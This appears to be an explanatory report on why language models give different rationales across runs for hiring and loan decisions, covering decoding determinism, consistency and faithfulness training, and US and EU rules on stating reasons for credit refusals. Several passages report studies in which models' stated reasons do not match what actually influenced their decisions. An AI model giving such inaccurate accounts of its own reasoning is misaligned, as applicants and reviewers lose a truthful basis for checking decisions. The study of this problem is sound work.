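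Letting the agents debate before they answer does not reliably remove the problem. In Wang and Yang's tests on a medical reasoning benchmark, debate reduced the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the average similarity of the reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. Contradictions may have dropped partly because the researchers excluded harder questions, those on which no two agents agreed after the debate.

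### Shared errors that raise no alarm

The model that rejects applicants by postcode and always gives insufficient experience as the reason would never trigger a referral, however often the employer ran it. Unanimous errors may be most common in the cases where review matters most. On a benchmark of expert-level medical questions, 79.0% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong. A verdict that stays the same on every rerun can also change when challenged, as with the judges in Dutta and Moharir's study that reversed about half of their verdicts.

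An employer may therefore do better to use a different model for some of the extra runs. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that agreement with two large models from other families predicted Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did. A typical pair of models was not significantly better than the samples, so the choice of models matters. For Phi-3-mini, there was no gain.

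A second model can also check the answer directly. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tested ways to predict whether database queries written by models were correct. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.618, compared with 0.712 when GPT-4o checked the query. In the hiring case, a second model could expose the postcode rule by advancing applicants the first model rejects, unless it had learned the same rule.

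## Training and decoding for more consistent rationales

An employer could also try to prevent rationales from disagreeing, instead of using the disagreement as a warning. The available methods have three aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the others:

- the same text on every run, so that the rejected applicant gets an identical rationale however often the employer reruns the model;
- the same reasons on every run, so that every rationale cites the missing certificate, in whatever words;
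- reasons that hold across related cases, so that a model that rejects one applicant for lacking the certificate does not advance another who lacks it too.

### The same text on every run

The usual ways to get identical text are to set the temperature to zero, which should produce greedy decoding, or to fix the seed. Many current services do not offer these controls. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 fails if it sets any temperature other than the default. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, accepts a temperature of zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 family and returns a normal answer, but the setting has no effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts 33 models that ignore or reject a temperature setting and 25 that accept no seed. The model developer Cohere accepts a seed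 but warns that model updates may stop an old seed from reproducing its output.

An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can choose these settings, but the text may still vary. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) explains that vLLM, a popular program for running models, allocates memory according to how much is free when it starts. After a restart, vLLM may therefore batch the same requests differently, which changes the rounding in the model's calculations.

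Batch-invariant code, which gave Thinking Machines 1,000 identical texts, solves this problem but slows the server. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 19.4 milliseconds per generation step with standard code and 88.4 with batch-invariant code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a much lower overhead of about 34% for an optimized version in another program. One user's request can also slow everyone else's. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode but only 415 when one request required deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower code.

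Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. Most standard routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt separately, then adds dummy requests to keep the batch size fixed during text generation. This took 32.6 milliseconds per step. Identical results are guaranteed only with the same model weights, hardware and software, so an employer who wants to reproduce a rationale two years later would have to preserve the whole system.

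### What a repeatable rationale preserves

Exact repetition lets an auditor regenerate the rationale that an applicant received. It also lets a researcher who edits an application, like Rastogi, attribute any change in the output to the edit. But a repeatable rationale may still be just one arbitrary choice among those the model could have produced.

Suppose the decoder picks the main reason in the screening case by drawing a number between 0 and 1. Numbers up to 0.44 select the certificate, and those from 0.44 to 0.74 select short tenure. With a seed that always draws 0.43, the decoder selects the certificate every time. A second applicant has the same weaknesses but words his application slightly differently, which lowers the certificate's share to 0.42. For him, the same seed selects tenure every time. Fixing the seed makes both rationales reproducible, but the difference between them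 is still arbitrary.

Fixed settings also hide the variation from anyone who tests for it. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had small open models place medical orders in a simulated record system, repeating each task five times. They avoided greedy decoding because it was exactly reproducible on their computers and would have shown no differences. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and in 28 of them the runs that placed an order differed in a code, value or dose. The study measured actions rather than rationales, but a single rationale can hide the same kind of variation. An auditor checking how much a model's reasons vary should therefore ask for runs with many different seeds.

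### The same reasons on every run

The simplest way to make the reasons agree is to give the model a fixed list. The software can enforce the list by ruling out every other option and rescaling the remaining probabilities:

p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ, summed over the reasons j on the list

If the employer's list omits "vague project descriptions", the certificate's share rises from 44% to 54%, tenure's from 30% to 37% and the career gap's from 8% to 10%. The chance that two runs give the same reason rises from 32% to 43%. Nothing about the verdict has changed, so the higher agreement does not mean the model has a clearer reason for rejecting the applicant.

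Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, consider predefined lists impractical for mortgages because an application has too many features and only a few matter in each case. That objection is weaker for a job with five or six stated requirements. A list can also leave out the real reason, which is a more serious problem. An employer could avoid this by having ordinary software make the decision and report which rule the applicant failed, but then the language model would no longer be deciding.

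Requiring a quotation makes a rationale easier to check against the application. It may also make the cited evidence more consistent, since Shergadwala's judges nearly always quoted the same words when a question concerned a set phrase. But a model can quote a passage accurately without relying on it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two older models to classify short texts and name the single most important word. When they hid that word, the classification changed in only 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the model and task.

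Part of the reason is that many texts have no single decisive word. On one task, Doi and colleagues hid each word in turn to find the most influential one, and hiding that word changed the classification in only 30% to 34% of cases. Hiding the words that the models named changed it in 12% to 13%, so the models often missed a decisive word when there was one.

The third option is to sample several rationales and report the most common reason. In the screening case, taking the most common of five reasons, with ties broken at random, would give:

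| Main reason | One sample | Most common of five |
|---|---|---|
| Missing certificate | 44% | 55% |
| Short tenure | 30% | 29% |
| Vague project descriptions | 18% | 13% |
| Career gap | 8% | 3% |

Two such selections would agree 41% of the time, compared with 32% for single samples, a small improvement for five times the computation. Selecting the certificate 95% of the time would take about 100 samples. If one token determines the reason, greedy decoding gets the same result in a single run.

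Selection also makes rare reasons appear even less often. An auditor looking for discrimination would see the career gap in 3% of the reported rationales instead of 8%. An employer can keep this information by storing all the samples and how often each reason appeared, even if the applicant receives only one reason.

### Reasons that hold across related cases

Explanation-consistency fine-tuning, introduced by Chen and colleagues in January 2024, trains a model so that its answers to related questions fit its explanations. They built the training data in two steps:

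1. GPT-4 read a question and its explanation, and wrote follow-up questions that the explanation could answer. For "Can sparrows fly?" and "All birds can fly", one follow-up might be "Can penguins fly?"
2. Claude 2 answered the follow-up questions and explained its answers. Its prompt contained the original question and explanation, with an instruction to stay consistent with them.

They then trained Llama 2 13B on the results. Consistency, measured as simulation precision, rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on four training datasets, a relative improvement of 10.0%. On seven datasets not used in training, the average rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, which they report as a relative improvement of 4.5%. GPT-4 also wrote the follow-up questions for the test, so the test closely resembled the training.

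The results were less uniform across datasets when the follow-up only reworded the original question. Average consistency rose from 73.7% to 77.1%, but scores on four of the seven datasets changed by less than two points, and one of those four scores fell. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that consistency improved on every dataset for both kinds of follow-up.

The method can reward a model for being consistently wrong. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the consistent answer to the second question is that penguins can fly. In practice, average accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, although it fell on three of the seven new datasets. Some of the gain may have come from the stronger models that wrote the training data. When Llama 2 wrote its own training data for one dataset, consistency still improved by 4.4%, but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

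Consistency can improve because the explanation becomes more accurate or because the model's other answers change. In one example about the release order of two films, the explanation stayed essentially the same, but its consistency score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model answered the related questions differently. A hiring model could likewise make "the applicant lacks the certificate" a consistent reason by rejecting everyone without the certificate, including people it used to advance, which would change the employer's hiring policy.

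Chen and colleagues' score is lower when an explanation conflicts with the model's other answers, which is one sign of unfaithfulness. They did not measure faithfulness itself, and the score would miss an influence on the model's answer that stays the same across the follow-up questions.

### Training a model to decide and explain mortgages

Cheng and colleagues' method, called LEXMA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on US mortgage applications from 2024. The model reasons in private notes, writes a short explanation, and then approves or denies the loan. Training had three stages:

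1. The model imitated explanations and decisions that GPT-5 had written for 30,000 applications. If GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, it got one chance to revise its response.
2. On 15,000 other applications, the model earned a reward of 1 if its decision matched the lender's and 0 if it did not.
3. To produce messages for applicants, the researchers trained an additional set of parameters on 1,000 applications. The reward was 1 point for writing at or below an eighth-grade reading level, plus up to 1 point for polite phrases.

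In the second stage, the model produced several outputs for each application, and the training signal was each output's reward minus the group's average. If six of eight outputs make the right decision, each of the six gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and each of the other two gets −0.75. The six correct outputs get the same credit even if they give six different reasons, so this reward does not directly encourage consistent rationales.

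Lenders had approved about three quarters of the applications. The table's last column follows from the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report for each system.

| System | Accuracy | Share of the lenders' denials that it approved (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, writing for loan officers | 63.9% | 35% |
| LEXMA, writing for loan officers | 84.5% | 30% |
| LEXMA, writing for applicants, before the tone training | 84.0% | 30% |
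| LEXMA, writing for applicants, after the tone training | 82.5% | 60% |
| XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees | 87.5% | 25% |
| Approving everyone | about 75% | 100% |

LEXMA was much more accurate than GPT-5, but GPT-5 did worse than a rule that approves everyone. XGBoost was more accurate than LEXMA.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tone training left the decisions essentially unchanged, because the overall scores barely moved. But the training roughly doubled the share of denied applications that the model approved. The version for loan officers approved about 74% of applicants and the final version for applicants approved about 87%, so at least one applicant in eight would get different decisions from the two. Rewarding readable, polite messages seems to have changed the decisions as well as the wording, even though the researchers designed the system to keep them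 separate.

The human evaluation tested which explanations readers preferred, not whether they were faithful. Three loan professionals preferred LEXMA's explanation to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public preferred its message in 418 of 536. The two models could reach different decisions on the same application. On the full test set, the final LEXMA version for applicants approved about 87% of applications and the untrained model about 59%, so some readers may simply have preferred an approval to a denial.

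Cheng and colleagues argue that LEXMA's explanations are closely tied to its decisions because the explanation comes first and the reward also applies to it. But the order alone does not show that the explanation influences the decision. They report no test of whether changing the explanation, or the facts it cites, changes the decision. They also ran LEXMA at temperature zero, so their results do not show how much its reasons vary.

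### Training for faithful rationales

Two other studies trained models for faithfulness directly. Neither measured whether the explanations also became more consistent from run to run.

Doi and colleagues used the most influential word in each text as a training target. With w for a word, x for the text, x₋w for the text with w hidden, and ŷ for the model's classification, the word's influence is:

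I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x₋w)

They trained the models to name the word with the highest value, to hide it, or to replace it so that the classification would change. They then followed the trained models' explanations on new texts and checked whether the classification changed. It changed more often than before training in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. In the most basic version, the share of classifications that changed rose from 12% to 30% when the smaller model classified the sentiment of short messages. Accuracy did not change significantly. Training the models on correct classifications instead brought little or no benefit, so the improvement was not just a result of extra training.

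This kind of training would probably make explanations more consistent too, because each text has a single target word. But even after training, hiding the word a model named usually did not change the classification.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a reinforcement learning method for longer explanations. The researchers inserted a word into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned a word that had changed the answer or left out a word that had not, and 0 otherwise. The inserted word had changed the answer in exactly half of the training examples, so a model that always mentioned it would be rewarded only half the time.

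The test score was the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. It started near zero and reached 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If a model mentions the word half the time, a correlation of 0.54 means it correctly mentions or omits the word in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers also tried ordinary supervised training, in which the models only had to say whether the inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned this about equally well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. But their explanations still tended to leave out the influential words, so a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it in its explanations.

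These results need some caution. For a second kind of insertion, hints such as a teacher's opinion, the paper gives the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both training methods. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also recorded before training which insertions changed the answers, and never updated those records. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final test used the trained models' decisions or the original ones. If it used the original ones, the scores measure how well the trained models' explanations describe the original model.

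The researchers did not measure how training affected the models' accuracy on the questions. The explanations became shorter after training, especially when they left out the inserted word. A shorter explanation is less likely to include something irrelevant, but it also gives a reviewer less to check.

Both methods would train the model incorrectly in an overdetermined case, because they measure influence by changing one thing at a time. If the missing certificate and short tenure were each enough for a rejection, such a reward would teach the model to leave out both, although both are true reasons. A developer could calculate the reward from changes to several facts at once, but this would require many more runs for each training example.

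## Variable rationales as legally required reasons

US law generally lets an employer reject a job applicant without saying why, but a lender must give its reasons for any adverse action, which includes refusing credit and worsening the terms of existing credit. A lender that uses a language model therefore needs to know whether a rationale that changes from run to run can serve as the legally required reason for a refusal.

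### What a lender has to state

The main duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Shanklin and colleagues trace this requirement to amendments from 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and an official commentary on it. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state the specific reasons or say that the applicant has a right to them.

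A vague reason does not satisfy the regulation. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the passage under which it is not enough to cite internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds more detail:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
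- If a scoring system made the decision, the notice may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not omit any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender must give the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

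The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds separate duties. *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that a lender that relied on a consumer report must name the company that supplied it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The commentary says that disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the credit score and not the refusal. A lender whose model gives unstable reasons therefore cannot use them in place of its own reasons.

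The commentary does not mention language models, and its categories fit them poorly. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically validated scoring system as "judgmental", which would probably include a language model that reads an application and decides. But the commentary requires the reasons for a judgmental decision to relate to facts reviewed by "the person making the decision", and here there is no such person. A lender could argue that the model reviewed everything in its prompt, so any true fact in the application qualifies as a reason. That reading would make the word "principal" meaningless, because the lender could cite a fact that had no influence on the refusal.

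Some lenders use a scorecard first and a closer review afterward. If an application passes the scorecard but fails the review, the commentary requires the lender to give reasons from the review, even when the scorecard covered the same factors. A lender whose language model rejects an applicant at the review stage therefore cannot give the scorecard's tidier reasons instead.

### What still binds lenders at the end of 2026

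The CFPB addressed algorithms in two circulars, which state how it reads the law. In 2022, it said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. In 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the nearest item on a sample form when that item did not reflect the actual reason.

Neither circular is in effect today. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* confirms that the bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, as part of a group of 67 documents. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which supports lawyers for consumers, points out that the bureau's notice does not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. In a separate article, NCLC (2025)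 explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn guidance in court.

The withdrawal did not change the duty, because the circulars only interpreted it. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary still require specific and accurate principal reasons. Lenders no longer have a clear official statement that complexity is no excuse, but complex models are still not exempt.

A later rule changed Regulation B but not its notice requirements. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, the rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results, regardless of the lender's intent. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews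 new federal rules for Congress, lists the same three subjects in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination remain in place.

Accurate reasons may matter more now that applicants who suspect discrimination can no longer rely on the effects test in Regulation B, because the lender's actual grounds become central. Shanklin and colleagues write that Congress expected notices to deter discrimination by forcing lenders to explain themselves. Notices fail to do this if a lender can state a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

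In November 2026 the nonprofit group Better Markets criticized a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. ECOA already requires specific reasons whatever technology a lender uses, so the criticism is stronger where it concerns whether examiners will check those reasons.

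Colorado will add its own requirements on January 1, 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Access to the data would help an applicant notice that a rationale misstates her income, but it would not show her which of the correct entries led to the refusal.

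### One applicant and four possible notices

In a hypothetical case, a bank runs a language model 50 times on the same personal loan application, and the result is a refusal every time. The model gives late payments as the principal reason in 20 runs, high debt compared with income in 16, a short credit history in 10 and a recent change of job in 4. All four facts are true of the applicant. Whether the bank's refusal notice is lawful depends largely on how the bank made the decision.

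Suppose the bank has a written policy that any one of the four weaknesses requires a refusal. Ordinary software applies the policy, and the language model only writes the notice. Every version of the notice names a true and sufficient reason but leaves out the other three. The commentary's ban on omitting a principal reason is written for scoring systems, but the commentary also requires a lender to disclose a factor that triggers an automatic refusal. The bank can solve the problem by listing all four reasons, which fits within the commentary's advice on length and means the model no longer selects which reasons to give.

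If the language model itself reads the application and refuses the loan, the bank has no policy to consult, only the model's text. The refusal may have depended on late payments, on all four weaknesses, or on the applicant's postcode. Listing all four weaknesses in every notice or fixing the random seed would make the notices match, but neither would show that any of the four affected the decision.

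A bank could defend the variable notice on three grounds. An applicant receives only one notice, and the law requires that notice to be accurate, not that another run would repeat it. Human loan officers may also describe similar refusals differently. Most importantly, the commentary allows different methods of selecting reasons, which can produce different results. One approved method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the applicant is 12 points below the first average on late payments and 15 below on debt, but 25 and 18 points below the second. The top reason is then debt under the first method and late payments under the second.

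This defense works better for the bank with a written policy than for the bank whose model decides. Both approved methods start from the points that the scoring system assigned, so a lender that applies either one consistently will give the same applicant the same reasons. Sampling from a language model has no comparable starting point. A bank could also abuse sampling by rerunning the model until it cites the reason the bank prefers. If the short credit history appears in 20% of runs, the bank has an 89% chance of getting at least one rationale that cites it in ten attempts.

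Variation alone therefore does not make a notice unlawful, but it is a sign that the bank may not know the reasons for its refusal. The bank needs evidence from counterfactual edits that the cited facts affected the decision. Without it, the only support for the claim that the notice describes factors "actually considered" is the model's own explanation.

### When calculated reasons disagree

Even a bank that can calculate every factor's influence has to decide what counts as a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors, using B-Shap, a relative of SHAP. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

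In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Share under B-Shap | Reduction if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
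| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would select the other two, so the two notices would share no reasons even though the model, the applicant and the calculations are the same. If the credit use entry were wrong, the B-Shap notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

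Correcting one factor at a time is not always better, because when either of two weaknesses is enough to trigger a penalty, this method attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice do not settle the choice. They do think those purposes favor a reference profile close to the threshold for approval, because the applicant wants to know where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for such a profile, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor.

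Some disagreement about reasons is thus legitimate and would remain if lenders never used language models. Unlike with a language model's varying rationales, a lender can write down a calculation, defend it and apply it to everyone.

### Why one true reason can lead to another refusal

A correct notice may still be poor guidance. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, published in November 2026, illustrates this with a family that applies for public housing. The family's net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a suitable home. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars admission. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be turned down because of the home.

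*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gives an exact condition for when an explanation offers a way out. As in Darwiche and Hirth's definition, a reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the refusal of this particular request. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out the request itself. Then:

Some change to C reverses the decision ⇔ C shares at least one fact with every reason

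To prove this, first suppose C shares no fact with one of the reasons. That reason then stays intact however the applicant changes C, and it still guarantees a refusal. Conversely, suppose no change to C would reverse the refusal. Then the facts outside C guarantee the refusal by themselves, so they contain a complete reason that shares no fact with C. Therefore, if C shares a fact with every reason, some change to C must reverse the refusal.

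The housing case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. An explanation that cites only the assets misses the home, so it cannot help. Citing a single reason is enough only when that reason overlaps with all the others. This was true in one of the seven rule systems in the study, where all the reasons shared a fact about the user's role. In each of the other six, at least 95% of the possible refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was enough.

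The seven systems covered access to computer resources, food assistance, student aid and public housing. Exact rules determined each decision, and a language model only explained it. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. In cases with several reasons, the share of explanations that could lead to a reversal was 92% to 99% for the five leading commercial models, 44% to 97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and 23% to 70% for smaller ones. The leading models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

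Checks of correctness could not detect the problem. The study tested how well checking whether an explanation named a reason that applied could separate useful explanations from useless ones. On cases with several reasons, the check had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. This follows from the condition above, because an explanation that names one true reason passes the check as easily as one that names them all. When only one reason existed, the same check had an AUROC of 0.93 for the small open models.

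Language-model judges also did poorly when asked whether the stated reasons were true. GPT-6 Luna's ratings had an AUROC of 0.62 on that question, but 0.97 when it was asked whether changing the cited facts would reverse the decision. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67 on the second question, so a reviewer needs to check the judge as well as choose the right question.

Asking the models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised success rates by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference. Three small models averaged 95% when given a complete, calculated list of reasons.

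These rates are optimistic because an explanation counts as useful if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it never suggests. When the researcher asked three small models for specific changes and applied them exactly, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval. The rule systems are also simplified, and the share of cases with several reasons does not reflect how often real applicants have several. But the condition is a mathematical result and would also apply to a lender with fixed rules.

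The loan applicant has four weaknesses that each require a refusal. If each notice named only one, she could correct each problem as she learned of it and still be refused four times before her fifth application succeeded. Regulation B does not require a notice to contain a plan for approval, but Shanklin and colleagues say one of its purposes is to help applicants improve or correct their applications. A notice with all four reasons would serve that purpose better. If there were five independent reasons, a lender that listed only four would follow the commentary's advice on length but still leave the applicant facing another refusal.

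### Calculating the reasons and letting the model word them

A lender can avoid most of these problems by separating the decision from the writing:

1. A scorecard, a statistical model or a set of rules makes the decision.
2. Ordinary software calculates the principal reasons with a fixed, documented method.
3. A language model turns those reasons into readable sentences.
4. Software checks that the text names every calculated reason and no others.

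In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement and the alternative, in which a language model infers the reasons. To predict defaults from 24 facts about each borrower, they trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and XGBoost, a tree-based model. They then ranked the facts by their influence on each prediction and gave the cases to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

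When the prompt contained the ranking, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, a reference to delinquencies in the past two months instead of two years. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the models were told to reproduce a list of names in the same order. They wrote no sentences, so they could not describe a favorable factor as harmful, as language models did in the tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues.

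When the prompt contained the borrower's details and the predicted risk but no ranking, the models had to infer the four most important facts. The table shows the average share they got right.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
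| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Choosing four of the 24 facts at random would give an average of 17%. Without examples, half of the results in the table are below that level and the rest are only slightly above it. None of the 2,994 valid answers without examples contained all four facts, and only 21 of the 3,000 answers with examples did. A lender that asked one of these models to guess the reasons for a separate credit model's decisions would nearly always send an incomplete or inaccurate notice.

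The reference rankings appear to order facts by the size of their influence in either direction, while a notice needs the facts that counted against the applicant. In one of the examples in the prompts, two of the four "correct" facts are the upper and lower ends of the same credit score range, four points apart. These flaws may partly explain the low scores for logistic regression. The experiment also asked language models to explain another system's predictions, so it does not measure how well a model explains its own decisions. Tests of models' own decisions also found frequent mismatches between stated and measured importance.

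Calculating the reasons first limits the variation to wording, and lets the lender reproduce the reasons even if the language model changes. But it only works if software can calculate the reasons from the decision process, which is a drawback for a lender that wants a language model to weigh free text, such as a business plan. The lender could have the model extract facts from the text and let a scorecard make the decision, but errors in the extracted facts would then affect both the decision and the notice.

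The last step may not need a language model. Regulation B accepts a phrase as short as "length of residence", so a lender could store one approved sentence for each factor. That would eliminate variation in wording and the risk of a reversed factor. A language model is more useful for answering an applicant's questions about the notice, provided its answers stay within the calculated reasons.

### Explanations of credit decisions in the EU

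The EU's main rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites a 2017 paper for the view that this covers only the general logic, not individual decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the right more broadly.

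In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 27, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

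This standard would probably expose the same weakness that Regulation B does. A rationale with no shown link to the refusal does not describe the procedure actually applied, even if it is clear. A lender can also test the court's suggestion about different data by editing the application. A company owes this particular explanation only on request, whereas a US lender must notify applicants without being asked.

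Two newer laws add to this right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, lets consumers request a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and a human review of the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions, including credit scoring. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules that classify such systems as high-risk from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, so borrowers will probably have to rely on the GDPR and the directive until then.
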